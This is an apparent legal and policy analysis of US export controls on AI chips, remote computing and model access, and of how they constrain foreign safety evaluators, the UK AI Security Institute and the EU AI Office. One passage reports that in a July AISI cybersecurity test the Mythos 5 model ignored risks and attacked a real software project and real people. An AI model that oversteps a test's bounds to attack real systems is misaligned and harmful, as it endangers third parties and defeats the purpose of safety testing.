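Dividing a customer's chips between two buildings does not help an operator stay below the threshold if BIS treats the sites as *linked data centres*, because it adds up their capacity. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator puts 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Indonesia for the same Chinese company. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, well below the limit, but if the customer's training run can use both sites together, BIS counts the total of 12,665,600. A digital link is enough to connect the sites, and the border makes no difference because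 the control applies worldwide.

Two sites that really operated separately would probably stay below the threshold. The customer would then have two smaller clusters, which are less useful for training one large model. The outcome is less clear if the operator keeps the sites apart and the customer connects them itself. Morrison Foerster expect the way BIS adds up capacity to be a major subject of the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

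### Customers behind customers

A data centre may not know who its computing power ultimately serves. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s in Johor to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the rule still applies because the computing is "for" a covered company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that computing "for" such a company includes training models for it, taking part in the training, or providing models to it.

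Providing models could be a very broad category. If the Singaporean company runs a chatbot with subscribers across Asia, some may be Chinese businesses. A sensible reading would count only the capacity that serves those businesses, but an operator would have trouble measuring that capacity when requests from thousands of customers share the same chips.

BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by creating foreign spin-offs. An exporter must therefore ask a data centre whether it checks who owns its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to this information.

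BIS already required screening for chip sales to China as a condition of getting a licence. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that this screening focused particularly on links to foreign militaries. Under the November rule, BIS expects exporters to make such checks to find out whether they need a licence at all.

### Changes of use and existing customers

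If a data centre operator in Johor starts with Malaysian banks as customers and signs up a large Chinese AI company a year later, it needs a licence for that in-country transfer. The operator is responsible even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in importing them. An American company that runs a data centre abroad is not exempt.

An exporter that ships chips without a licence generally has to warn the recipient about this. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) cites section 744.24(e) as the source of this duty. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

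This section does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips that stay in Oregon have not been exported or transferred within a foreign country, so the section doesn't stop their owner from renting them to a company in Shenzhen. That is an odd result for a rule about Chinese access to American computing power, though BIS presumably finds American data centres easier to monitor. The limits on US persons still apply in those data centres.

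Foreign data centres that already provided this much computing to covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS has up to 90 days to resolve an application and can pause that period, so an operator that applied on the first day might still be waiting at the deadline.

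It is also uncertain who qualifies for the 90 days. BIS refers to data centres that provide "significant" computing power but doesn't define "significant" for this purpose. WilmerHale think it probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also consider it unclear which existing arrangements are included.

BIS has exempted *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or posts that a shopper or social media user sees. A Chinese online retailer can rent more than 758 H100s for such a system if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must have been built exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and the retailer must use it for nothing else. The exemption doesn't cover a system that also writes product descriptions, because BIS excludes systems that generate new content. This distinction is sensible in principle, but modern recommender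 systems increasingly use the same technology as chatbots.

BIS will review all other applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or refusal. It can also send an is-informed letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that particular chips will end up in such a data centre.

### The older control and the rest of the November rule

BIS also used the November rule to announce how it interprets section 744.23(a)(3), a control it adopted in October 2023. According to BIS, the control has always covered chips exported on behalf of a covered company, including when the company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. There is no minimum number of chips. A data centre with 200 H100s that rents 150 of them to a Chinese company provides it with only 2,374,800 TPP, about a fifth of the new threshold. But the customer has 75 per cent of the computing power, so on BIS's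 reading, exporting the chips required a licence.

This is awkward for companies that believed they were renting out chips lawfully. BIS advises companies that violated the rules to disclose the violations voluntarily. National Law Review treats the announcement as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals significant but contestable. The companies have a good argument that they could rely on BIS's old cloud advice and that the words "for an entity" did not clearly override it.

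The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries applies even if the operator in Johor has no Chinese customers. BIS will consider national security, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. If the manufacturer uses the exclusion for American-owned buyers, it must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the TPP. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

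BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese company that couldn't buy or rent advanced chips might design its own and have them made abroad. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise. It also requires a licence when the designer of a controlled chip is neither "approved" nor "authorised". Holland & Knight point out that this immediately affects designers in Israel, who can't qualify as authorised and must already have approved status to avoid disruption.

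### Whether BIS can regulate computing services

WilmerHale objects that BIS may be regulating a service without clear authority from Congress, because ECRA lets it control the movement of items and a customer who rents computing power receives no item. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act strengthen the objection.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". An exporter already needed a licence to send advanced chips to covered companies, and BIS says it is now stopping those companies from getting the same computing power remotely. In BIS's argument, the chip is the item and renting it to a Chinese AI company is an end use. A change of end use within a foreign country was already a transfer under the EAR, so BIS doesn't need to treat computing power as an item.

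This seems a good answer for new shipments. BIS has long refused exports because of what a recipient will do with the goods, which can include running a service for someone else. This answer also leaves much of the old cloud advice intact. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

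The argument is much weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips and was already renting them to a Chinese company before November. Its chips, customer and use haven't changed, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer for BIS to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these 90-day licences would lift. It may be significant that BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions, which it can impose by controlling their next shipment of chips.

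ECRA's express powers over the activities of US persons are limited to weapons programmes and certain foreign military and intelligence services. A challenger could argue that Congress regulated services expressly when it wanted to, and did not give BIS a general power over foreign cloud companies. BIS would answer that it is using its separate power over items. The rule's requirements for exporters would probably survive this challenge, but the requirement that operators license unchanged services might not.

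Few companies are likely to challenge BIS in court. ECRA exempts BIS's actions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A data-centre operator that depends on American chips also has little reason to antagonise BIS, which decides whether it can buy more.

### Technical assistance as a controlled act

Governments can avoid this argument by explicitly covering services in the law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the US State Department administers, cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. They also control *defence services*, which include helping a foreign person to design, produce, test, repair, modify or operate one of these items. An American company needs the State Department's approval before providing such help, usually through a technical assistance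 agreement.

A service can need approval even if all the information it uses is public. An American laboratory that tests the targeting software of a foreign army's missile system is providing a defence service, whether or not it sends the army any secret files. A civilian chatbot isn't subject to the ITAR just because soldiers can use it, but a version built for a weapon may be.

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers technical assistance with dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It defines technical assistance to include repair, development, assembly, testing, maintenance and "any other technical service", as well as advice given by telephone. But Article 8 requires authorisation only if the national authorities have told the provider that items on the EU's control list are or may be intended for certain uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or military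 use in an arms-embargoed country. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend the controls to unlisted items.

The EU exempts public information and technical assistance to several allied countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. A Berlin evaluator that tests an American developer's model for the developer in California would therefore not need authorisation for technical assistance. The EU also exempts the minimum assistance necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export it has authorised. This exemption resembles the American exception for operation technology but covers the work as well as the know-how.

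### Where safety testing fits

In export law, "testing" mostly refers to equipment. A technician who checks that a repaired server works is doing maintenance, and the exception for operation technology covers the minimum know-how she needs. It would be hard to justify applying that exception to an evaluator who tests a model by asking it for help with a pathogen.

The exception allows technology that is necessary for "safe and efficient use", but this is a weak basis for sharing information with evaluators. The phrase concerns the safe running of the equipment or software that a supplier has exported, and a server can run well with a dangerous model on it. The exception also lets suppliers tell users how to operate something, whereas an evaluator usually wants the developer to reveal how its model behaves and perhaps how it works.

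The licence for a chip or a model does not normally cover safety testing. In most cases it doesn't have to, because testing as a service is outside the EAR. An American evaluator can contract with a civilian AI company in France, send it questions for its model and write a report without a licence for the service. A licence may still be required if either side sends or reveals controlled technology, or if BIS has issued an is-informed letter about the model.

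Testing needs separate authorisation when the evaluator is a US person who knows that the work may assist a restricted weapons or military-intelligence purpose, whatever the evaluator's intentions. If a Chinese military-intelligence agency hired an American to find out when its model gives unreliable answers, her findings would help the agency even if she took the job to prevent accidents. Testing a military item for a foreign customer can also need approval under the ITAR, and an EU evaluator may need authorisation under Article 8.

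The computing-power rule will seldom affect an evaluation. Renting chips abroad to run a Chinese developer's model could count as computing "for" a covered company. But the evaluator would need more than 757 H100s, or their equivalent, to cross the threshold, unless the evaluation was part of a larger arrangement with the same developer.

The table shows how these rules apply to the main services. "Restricted use" means the weapons and military-intelligence purposes in section 744.6, and "over the threshold" means that a foreign data centre provides covered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

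| Service | Operation know-how and updates (EAR 740.13) | Help from US persons (EAR 744.6) | Computing power (EAR 744.24) | Technical assistance (ITAR and EU law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Covers the minimum know-how, where the exception is available | Licence for a restricted use | Licence for controlled know-how sent to a data centre over the threshold | ITAR approval for foreign customers' military items; EU exempts the minimum for authorised exports |
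| Repair | Covers the minimum know-how; parts need separate authority | Licence for a restricted use | Licence for covered chips, servers or know-how sent to a data centre over the threshold | Same as installation |
| Software updates | Covers error fixes for the original recipient, but no new functions | Licence for a restricted use | Licence for controlled software sent to a data centre over the threshold | ITAR approval for military items; EU authorisation in Article 8 cases |
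| Fine-tuning | Not covered | Licence for a restricted use, including training a model for it | Licence if it takes covered companies' access over the threshold | ITAR approval if it modifies a military item; EU authorisation in Article 8 cases |
| Hosting | Not covered | Licence for a restricted use | Licence if it takes covered companies' access over the threshold | ITAR approval if it helps operate a military item; EU authorisation in Article 8 cases |
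| Safety testing of a model | Not covered; the service itself is normally outside the EAR | Licence for a restricted use, even if the aim is safety | Rarely relevant; licence if it takes covered companies' access over the threshold | ITAR approval for foreign customers' military items; EU authorisation in Article 8 cases |

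## When the evaluator needs an export licence

Testing a model is a service, which the EAR usually doesn't cover, but evaluators have to see some part of the model to test it, and what they see may count as an item under the EAR. Suppose a Californian developer hires a London evaluator to test an unreleased model. The evaluator's team has a British leader, a Canadian security specialist, a German engineer and a Singaporean biologist. They query the model from London, then work in a secure room at the developer's offices in California, and later share their findings with a European regulator.

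All four are foreign persons under the EAR, and so is the organisation they work for. The same would be true if they worked for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because the definition includes foreign governments and their agencies. The Singaporean biologist would no longer be a foreign person if she got a US green card. BIS's *Deemed Exports* also exempts "protected individuals", including people with asylum in the United States.

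The table lists what the developer might let the team see. The last column gives the likely licensing position since November for people from these four countries, if BIS has not sent the developer an is-informed letter.

| Material | Shown to the team in California | Sent to the team in London | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are object code | Export | Usually not, because they are probably EAR99 |
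| Source code | Deemed export | Export | Usually not, unless the code is on the control list |
| Internal technical documents | Deemed export of any technology in them | Export of any technology in them | Usually not, unless they contain listed technology |
| Ordinary answers and test scores | No release of technology | No export of technology | No |
| Answers that contain a controlled method | Deemed export | Export | Depends on the method and each person's country |

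### Testing from London

The team begins by typing questions in London and reading the answers. Under BIS's old advice on cloud services, the developer has not exported the model. BIS's *Part 734* also excludes from the regulations information that doesn't meet the definition of technology, and most answers don't meet it. The team therefore probably doesn't need a licence.

This is a little less certain if the developer also lets the team see the model's internal activations or its next-word probabilities, because these can reveal something about how the model works. But that information would probably be EAR99, like the weights, and could go to London without a licence.

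Commerce could try to treat the team's login as the export. Under section 734.19, a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorisation as the software. This makes sense for a customer who has a copy of a program and needs a code to unlock it. The rule is harder to apply to evaluators who send questions to a server in California. Also, a key to EAR99 software is itself EAR99.

If BIS sends the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, testing from London will probably require a licence. On Commerce's theory, every question from London is then an export, even if an American asks it, because the June letter applied to any destination worldwide. There are strong legal objections to this theory, but few developers would risk criminal penalties to give a tester access.

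### What happened to evaluators in 2026

Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone after the letter of 12 June. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that about 50 trusted organisations, some of them researchers, had been able to use Mythos 5. They presumably lost access too.

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that the British government was asking for an exemption, so far with little success. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain".

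No public record appears to show whether AISI kept any access between 12 and 30 June. Narayan's remark suggests it didn't, but he was making a case for British-made AI and may not have been thinking of the institute's testers. Commerce's partial exemption of 26 June probably didn't help AISI. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, Anthropic described the exempted organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

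By July, AISI, part of a foreign government, was testing Mythos 5. A few weeks earlier, Commerce had required a licence for a foreigner to ask the model anything. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes an AISI cybersecurity test that July in which the model tried to attack a real software project. Anthropic said the test ran without the safeguards it uses on its general-release models.

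AISI has no legal right to this access. AISI relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model, and that the reason was unconfirmed.

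Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had said only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. OpenAI did let the institute test its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it that same week.

Later in September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

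The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models. But he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A company that turns down a White House request breaks no export rule, because a request is not a licence requirement. In some ways, though, a request is worse for a foreign evaluator, because the developer can't apply for an exemption and AISI can't appeal. If a licence were required, the developer could apply for one, and BIS would have a deadline and would have to give a legal basis for a refusal.

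### The secure room in California

The London team now flies to California and sits at a computer in a locked room. If the screen shows only the model's answers, the developer probably doesn't need a licence unless it has received a letter. Its argument is even stronger than it was for the London queries, because nothing leaves the country and releasing object code inside the United States isn't a deemed export. The June letter expressly included deemed exports, so a similar letter would cover this access too.

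If the developer then shows the team its source code or internal documents, it makes a deemed export to each member's country. This has little practical effect for EAR99 material. But some of the code or documents may contain listed technology that needs a licence for Singapore but not for the UK, Canada or Germany. The developer could then show that technology to three members of the team without a licence, but would need one before showing it to the biologist.

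If the evaluator had lawfully received the same document in London, section 734.20 of the EAR would have allowed it to share the document with many of its employees. The British, Canadian and German team members would qualify because they are regular employees and nationals only of close allies, provided they read the document in an allied country or the United States. Someone who also had, say, a Brazilian passport would not qualify on this basis.

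For the Singaporean biologist, the evaluator would need effective procedures to prevent diversion. She would also need a British security clearance, unless the evaluator had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, screened her for substantive contacts with people from arms-embargoed countries, and kept records that BIS can inspect.

These allowances apply when an organisation outside the United States shares technology with its own staff, but not when a Californian developer shows it to one of those employees directly. Flying the team to the developer can therefore create a licensing problem that the evaluator could have solved by using the allowances in London.

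A government institute whose staff already have clearances could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a small charity that hires a specialist for a two-week test might not, because the specialist has to be a "permanent and regular employee".

If the German engineer takes home notes that contain controlled technology, he has exported them. BIS doesn't count this as an export if the notes are in a file with strong end-to-end encryption and he doesn't intend to store the file in an arms-embargoed country. But opening the file in London requires the same authorisation as sending him the notes unencrypted.

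### Why confidential tests lose the research exclusions

The EAR excludes published information and fundamental research, so a student in Singapore can read American papers on AI. Confidential testing before a model's release will usually fall outside both exclusions.

Under section 734.7, information counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Transcripts that the London team must keep secret under its contract don't meet this test. The exclusion does cover a draft paper that the team sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, as long as the team intends to make the contents public if the journal accepts the paper.

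Section 734.8 defines *fundamental research* as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". An ordinary non-disclosure agreement is such a restriction.

The evaluator may be able to avoid the problem by negotiating limits on the developer's right to review results before publication. BIS allows a sponsor to review results solely to remove confidential information it gave the researchers, or to protect its patents if this causes no more than a temporary delay. So the developer could have the right to remove its trade secrets without taking the findings outside the exclusion. If the developer could also suppress embarrassing findings, the exclusion would probably not apply.

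Even a good contract protects only the research results. Source code that the developer gives the team for fundamental research stays subject to the EAR.

Under these two exclusions, a team can have less trouble if it posts a dangerous finding on the internet than if it keeps it confidential. Suppose the model gives the team a new method for making a toxin. The responsible course is to tell the developer and keep the details quiet. But once the team decides to keep them confidential, they no longer count as fundamental research, and the team leader may need a licence to discuss them with the biologist at the next desk.

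The exclusion in section 734.10 might also help some evaluators and auditors. It covers certain technology, including EAR99 technology, that a company releases for a *standards-related activity*, such as checking whether a product conforms to a standard. The standard must be published or intended for publication. If the London team were checking the model against a published safety standard, the developer's EAR99 documents might fall outside the EAR for that purpose. This would matter if BIS sent a letter, because section 744.22, one of the grounds for the June letter, applies only to items subject to the EAR.

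The argument is untested. BIS could reply that most evaluations don't apply a standard because they are open-ended searches for dangerous abilities.

### When the test results are controlled technology

Most test results don't raise export-control concerns. A report that a model completed 14 of 20 biology tasks doesn't count as "technology" under export rules because it doesn't contain instructions for producing a virus, but the transcripts behind the score might count.

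The EAR control proprietary information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that such information can include a model's outputs during a test and what an evaluator later writes about them. An American evaluator in Washington who sends such results to a British colleague in Palo Alto may be making an export to the UK.

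A model's answer isn't controlled if it only repeats a published textbook. But a model trained entirely on public data can combine what it has learned into something new, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the result may be controlled information. Evaluators are looking for this kind of answer. On the London team, the biologist would have to compare a method with the scientific literature to find out whether it is new, but she may need a licence to read the answer.

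The EAR treat the team members differently. Many biological technologies can be exported without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. The UK, Canada and Germany are members but Singapore isn't, so the developer would probably have to apply to BIS for a licence for the biologist, which can take a month or more.

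The ITAR are stricter. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use and the related *technical data*, the information required to design, produce or operate them. If the model explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the developer might need the State Department's approval before any of the four could read the answer. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents.

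A developer that wants to finish its tests in a few weeks can delay the release, use only American evaluators, or take a legal risk. Using only Americans excludes the many leading biosecurity experts who are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science*, by researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them.

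BIS and the State Department can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. These would suit a stable team like the one in London, but they are less useful when a developer discovers halfway through a test that it needs another specialist.

The developer could also have an American read the raw transcripts and give the others only the scores. That would reduce the number of releases, but the biologist couldn't check whether the American had marked a subtle mistake correctly, which is a serious drawback in a test of expert knowledge.

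An EAR licence exception called GOV lets a foreign government agency receive some controlled technology for official use if the agency is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons. AISI's biological tests could plausibly qualify. A private company in London would have more difficulty qualifying with the same tests.

American testers might have a different worry, that getting a model to describe a biological weapon counts as unlicensed support for developing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, because testing a model to prevent misuse is different from developing a weapon. This seems right, but they want BIS to confirm it.

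It is hard to tell how often these rules have stopped a test. Bloomfield and colleagues don't cite a case in which the government penalised a company over a safety evaluation. Their best practical evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had an interest in lighter regulation, but it also knew what its own testers were finding difficult.

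The controls also give developers a reason to test their models before release, as long as they can do so lawfully. If a released model gives a foreign user a controlled method, the developer may be responsible for an unlicensed export.

### Sending the findings to a European regulator

Finally, the London team sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If the report contains scores, conclusions and a general description of the tests, the team probably doesn't need an American licence.

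If the report includes a biological method that is subject to the EAR, sending it from London to Brussels is a reexport, but the team may not need a licence because all EU countries belong to the Australia Group. If the method fell under the ITAR, the team would need the State Department's approval. The sensible course is to put any sensitive methods in a separate annex and send the main report without it.

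An is-informed letter about the model should not prevent the team from sending its conclusions, because they are not part of the model. Commerce would have a better argument against sending a very large archive of transcripts, which someone might use to train a rival model. The evaluator must also check its contract with the developer and British export law, since complying with the EAR doesn't exempt it from other countries' rules.

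### When the Commission wants to test the model itself

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, rather than rely on what the London team chooses to send. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this in two situations. The Office may check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it obtained under Article 91 aren't sufficient. It may also investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

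The Commission can ask for access through an online interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and nothing obvious would prevent it from choosing the London team.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

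RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these published powers with the US government's early access to new models, which depends on a classified threshold. RUSI also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer might therefore welcome the London team as its own contractor but resist the same people when they work for the Commission.

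The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission probably couldn't use Article 92 while the Californian model was still unreleased. Suppose the developer releases it in Europe, the Commission asks for access, and BIS then sends a letter like the one in June. On Commerce's theory, the developer would need a licence to let officials in Brussels query the model. It would risk American penalties for giving them access without one and a European fine for refusing.

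Neither American nor EU law overrides the other. Under section 734.12 of the EAR, complying with foreign law doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to comply with American law. The developer could tell the Commission that it had no lawful way to provide access, and the Commission might consider this when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. But it isn't clear that a foreign prohibition would be a complete defence. The conflict could not have arisen in this form during the June restrictions, because the Commission's powers under Article 92 didn't apply until 2 August 2026.

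If the developer had to choose, it would probably obey the American letter. Individuals who wilfully violate ECRA can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, whereas the AI Act fines the company. The developer could also withdraw the model from Europe, which might protect Europeans from its risks but would leave the Commission knowing little about those risks.

A licence would resolve the conflict, but BIS might not grant one before the Commission's deadline. BIS could also approve access for only some of the Commission's experts. If it approved the London team but not its Singaporean biologist, an American agency would in effect be choosing who could carry out a European investigation.

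The Commission could try to avoid this by appointing an American expert to test the model in the United States. The Act's criteria for experts concern competence, independence from AI developers and the ability to work carefully, so nationality isn't an obvious bar. Even on Commerce's theory, nothing is exported when an American uses the model in California, and she could send her conclusions to Brussels as long as they contained no controlled technology. But the Commission would have to trust her account of transcripts that its own officials might not be able to read.

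## Export arrangements that already admit outside testers and inspectors

AISI can test American models only when the companies agree. Companies that trade in advanced chips or nuclear fuel have less freedom to refuse outsiders, because the US government has made such exports depend on laboratory tests, reviews of data centres, visits to buyers and international inspections of nuclear material.

### The laboratory test for chips going to China

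Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these chips. The exporter must meet several conditions, including a test by an independent American laboratory.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 by AMD's own figures. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes refusal.

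The chips must also leave from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for chips that go to China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip travels to the United States for inspection and then on to China, according to Tom's Hardware. The American government collects a 25 per cent duty during the stop. This route allows an American laboratory to test the chips before the buyer receives them.

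The laboratory must meet three requirements:

- It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it.
- It may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and may gain nothing from the export except its fee.
- It must have the expertise to check the exporter's figures for TPP, memory bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with the chip, and the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware.

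The laboratory has to review every shipment, but it doesn't have to test every chip. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that the laboratory can test a "representative sampling of a batch" and that the laboratory chooses the sample. An exporter therefore can't hand over a few specially prepared chips. The regulation itself doesn't mention sampling or set a minimum number of chips to test.

The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, although BIS doesn't specify who owes the "fees" it mentions. If the chips match the application, the laboratory gives the exporter a certificate, which the exporter submits to BIS before shipping. BIS doesn't approve laboratories beforehand, but it can disqualify one "at any time and for any reason". The exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds a replacement.

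A laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient with its customer. The ban on financial stakes doesn't remove this incentive, because the fee is itself a financial interest. The threat of disqualification helps, as long as BIS can find out when a laboratory has been careless.

If the exporter neither provides the certificate nor commits to providing it before shipment, BIS returns to its presumption of refusal. Even with a good test result, BIS can refuse a licence because of the buyer or the intended use.

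The test covers less than BIS's announcement suggests. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that independent testing would verify each product's "performance and security". But under the regulation, the laboratory has to confirm only the chip's technical capabilities and functions. The exporter addresses security separately by describing how the buyer guards its building and screens its customers. The exporter must also list any customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, that will rent the chips remotely. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't require an independent tester to check them.

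### How the H200 scheme has worked

Some experts doubted from the start that the other conditions would work. In The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, the analyst Jay Goldberg predicted that the cap on sales (half of what the seller ships to American customers) might be difficult to enforce. Saif Khan, a former White House official, expected trouble enforcing the checks on Chinese cloud customers. He also estimated that the rule would allow about two million such chips into China, as much computing power as a typical American frontier AI company owns.

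Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Gets US License For Small Amount of H200 Exports To China* reports that Nvidia's first licence required an inspection in the United States. For months, hardly any of the chips went to China. Tom's Hardware later blamed delays at BIS, which had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and whose turnaround times had risen to 76 days. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes him telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

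By August, the Chinese government was also causing delays. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing was approving imports individually. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have American licences for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts the first sales at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue.

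Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The most likely reason is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

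The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters gave in December 2025, they would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR, so if the chips came through the licensing scheme, a laboratory should already have certified the shipments.

The scheme shows that an exporter will accept outside testing as a condition of a sale. But neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have published the name of a laboratory, the number of chips tested or any results, so the public can't tell how demanding the tests have been.

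The clearest known problem concerns a buyer, New Matrix, a Chinese company that Commerce cleared to buy H200s. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation of the company. The building at its address, in an industrial park near Beijing, was empty, and the park's property managers had no record of it. Its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front for related companies. Even if a laboratory in the United States tested every chip in the order, it would not detect these problems with the buyer.

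### Data centres that agreed to reviews

In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an older programme for trusted foreign buyers to cover data centres. An operator that passed a thorough review could then receive AI chips from American exporters without a separate licence for each order. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) notes that data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries were not eligible.

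The operator in Johor would have been a natural candidate. It would have told BIS about its owners, its customers, the security of its building and network, and how it planned to stop anyone from diverting the chips. A committee of officials from several US departments would then have decided whether to approve it. In return for easier access to chips, the operator would have had to keep records, report regularly to BIS and let American officials review its site. The government that granted the authorisation would also have chosen, paid and employed these officials.

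According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted data centres that house advanced AI to meet high standards of physical and cyber security. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further and split the authorisation in two. The firm says American companies and some from allied countries could get a single "universal" authorisation to build data centres in many countries, while other operators had to seek approval country by country. BIS also set baseline security requirements, based largely on the standards for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data.

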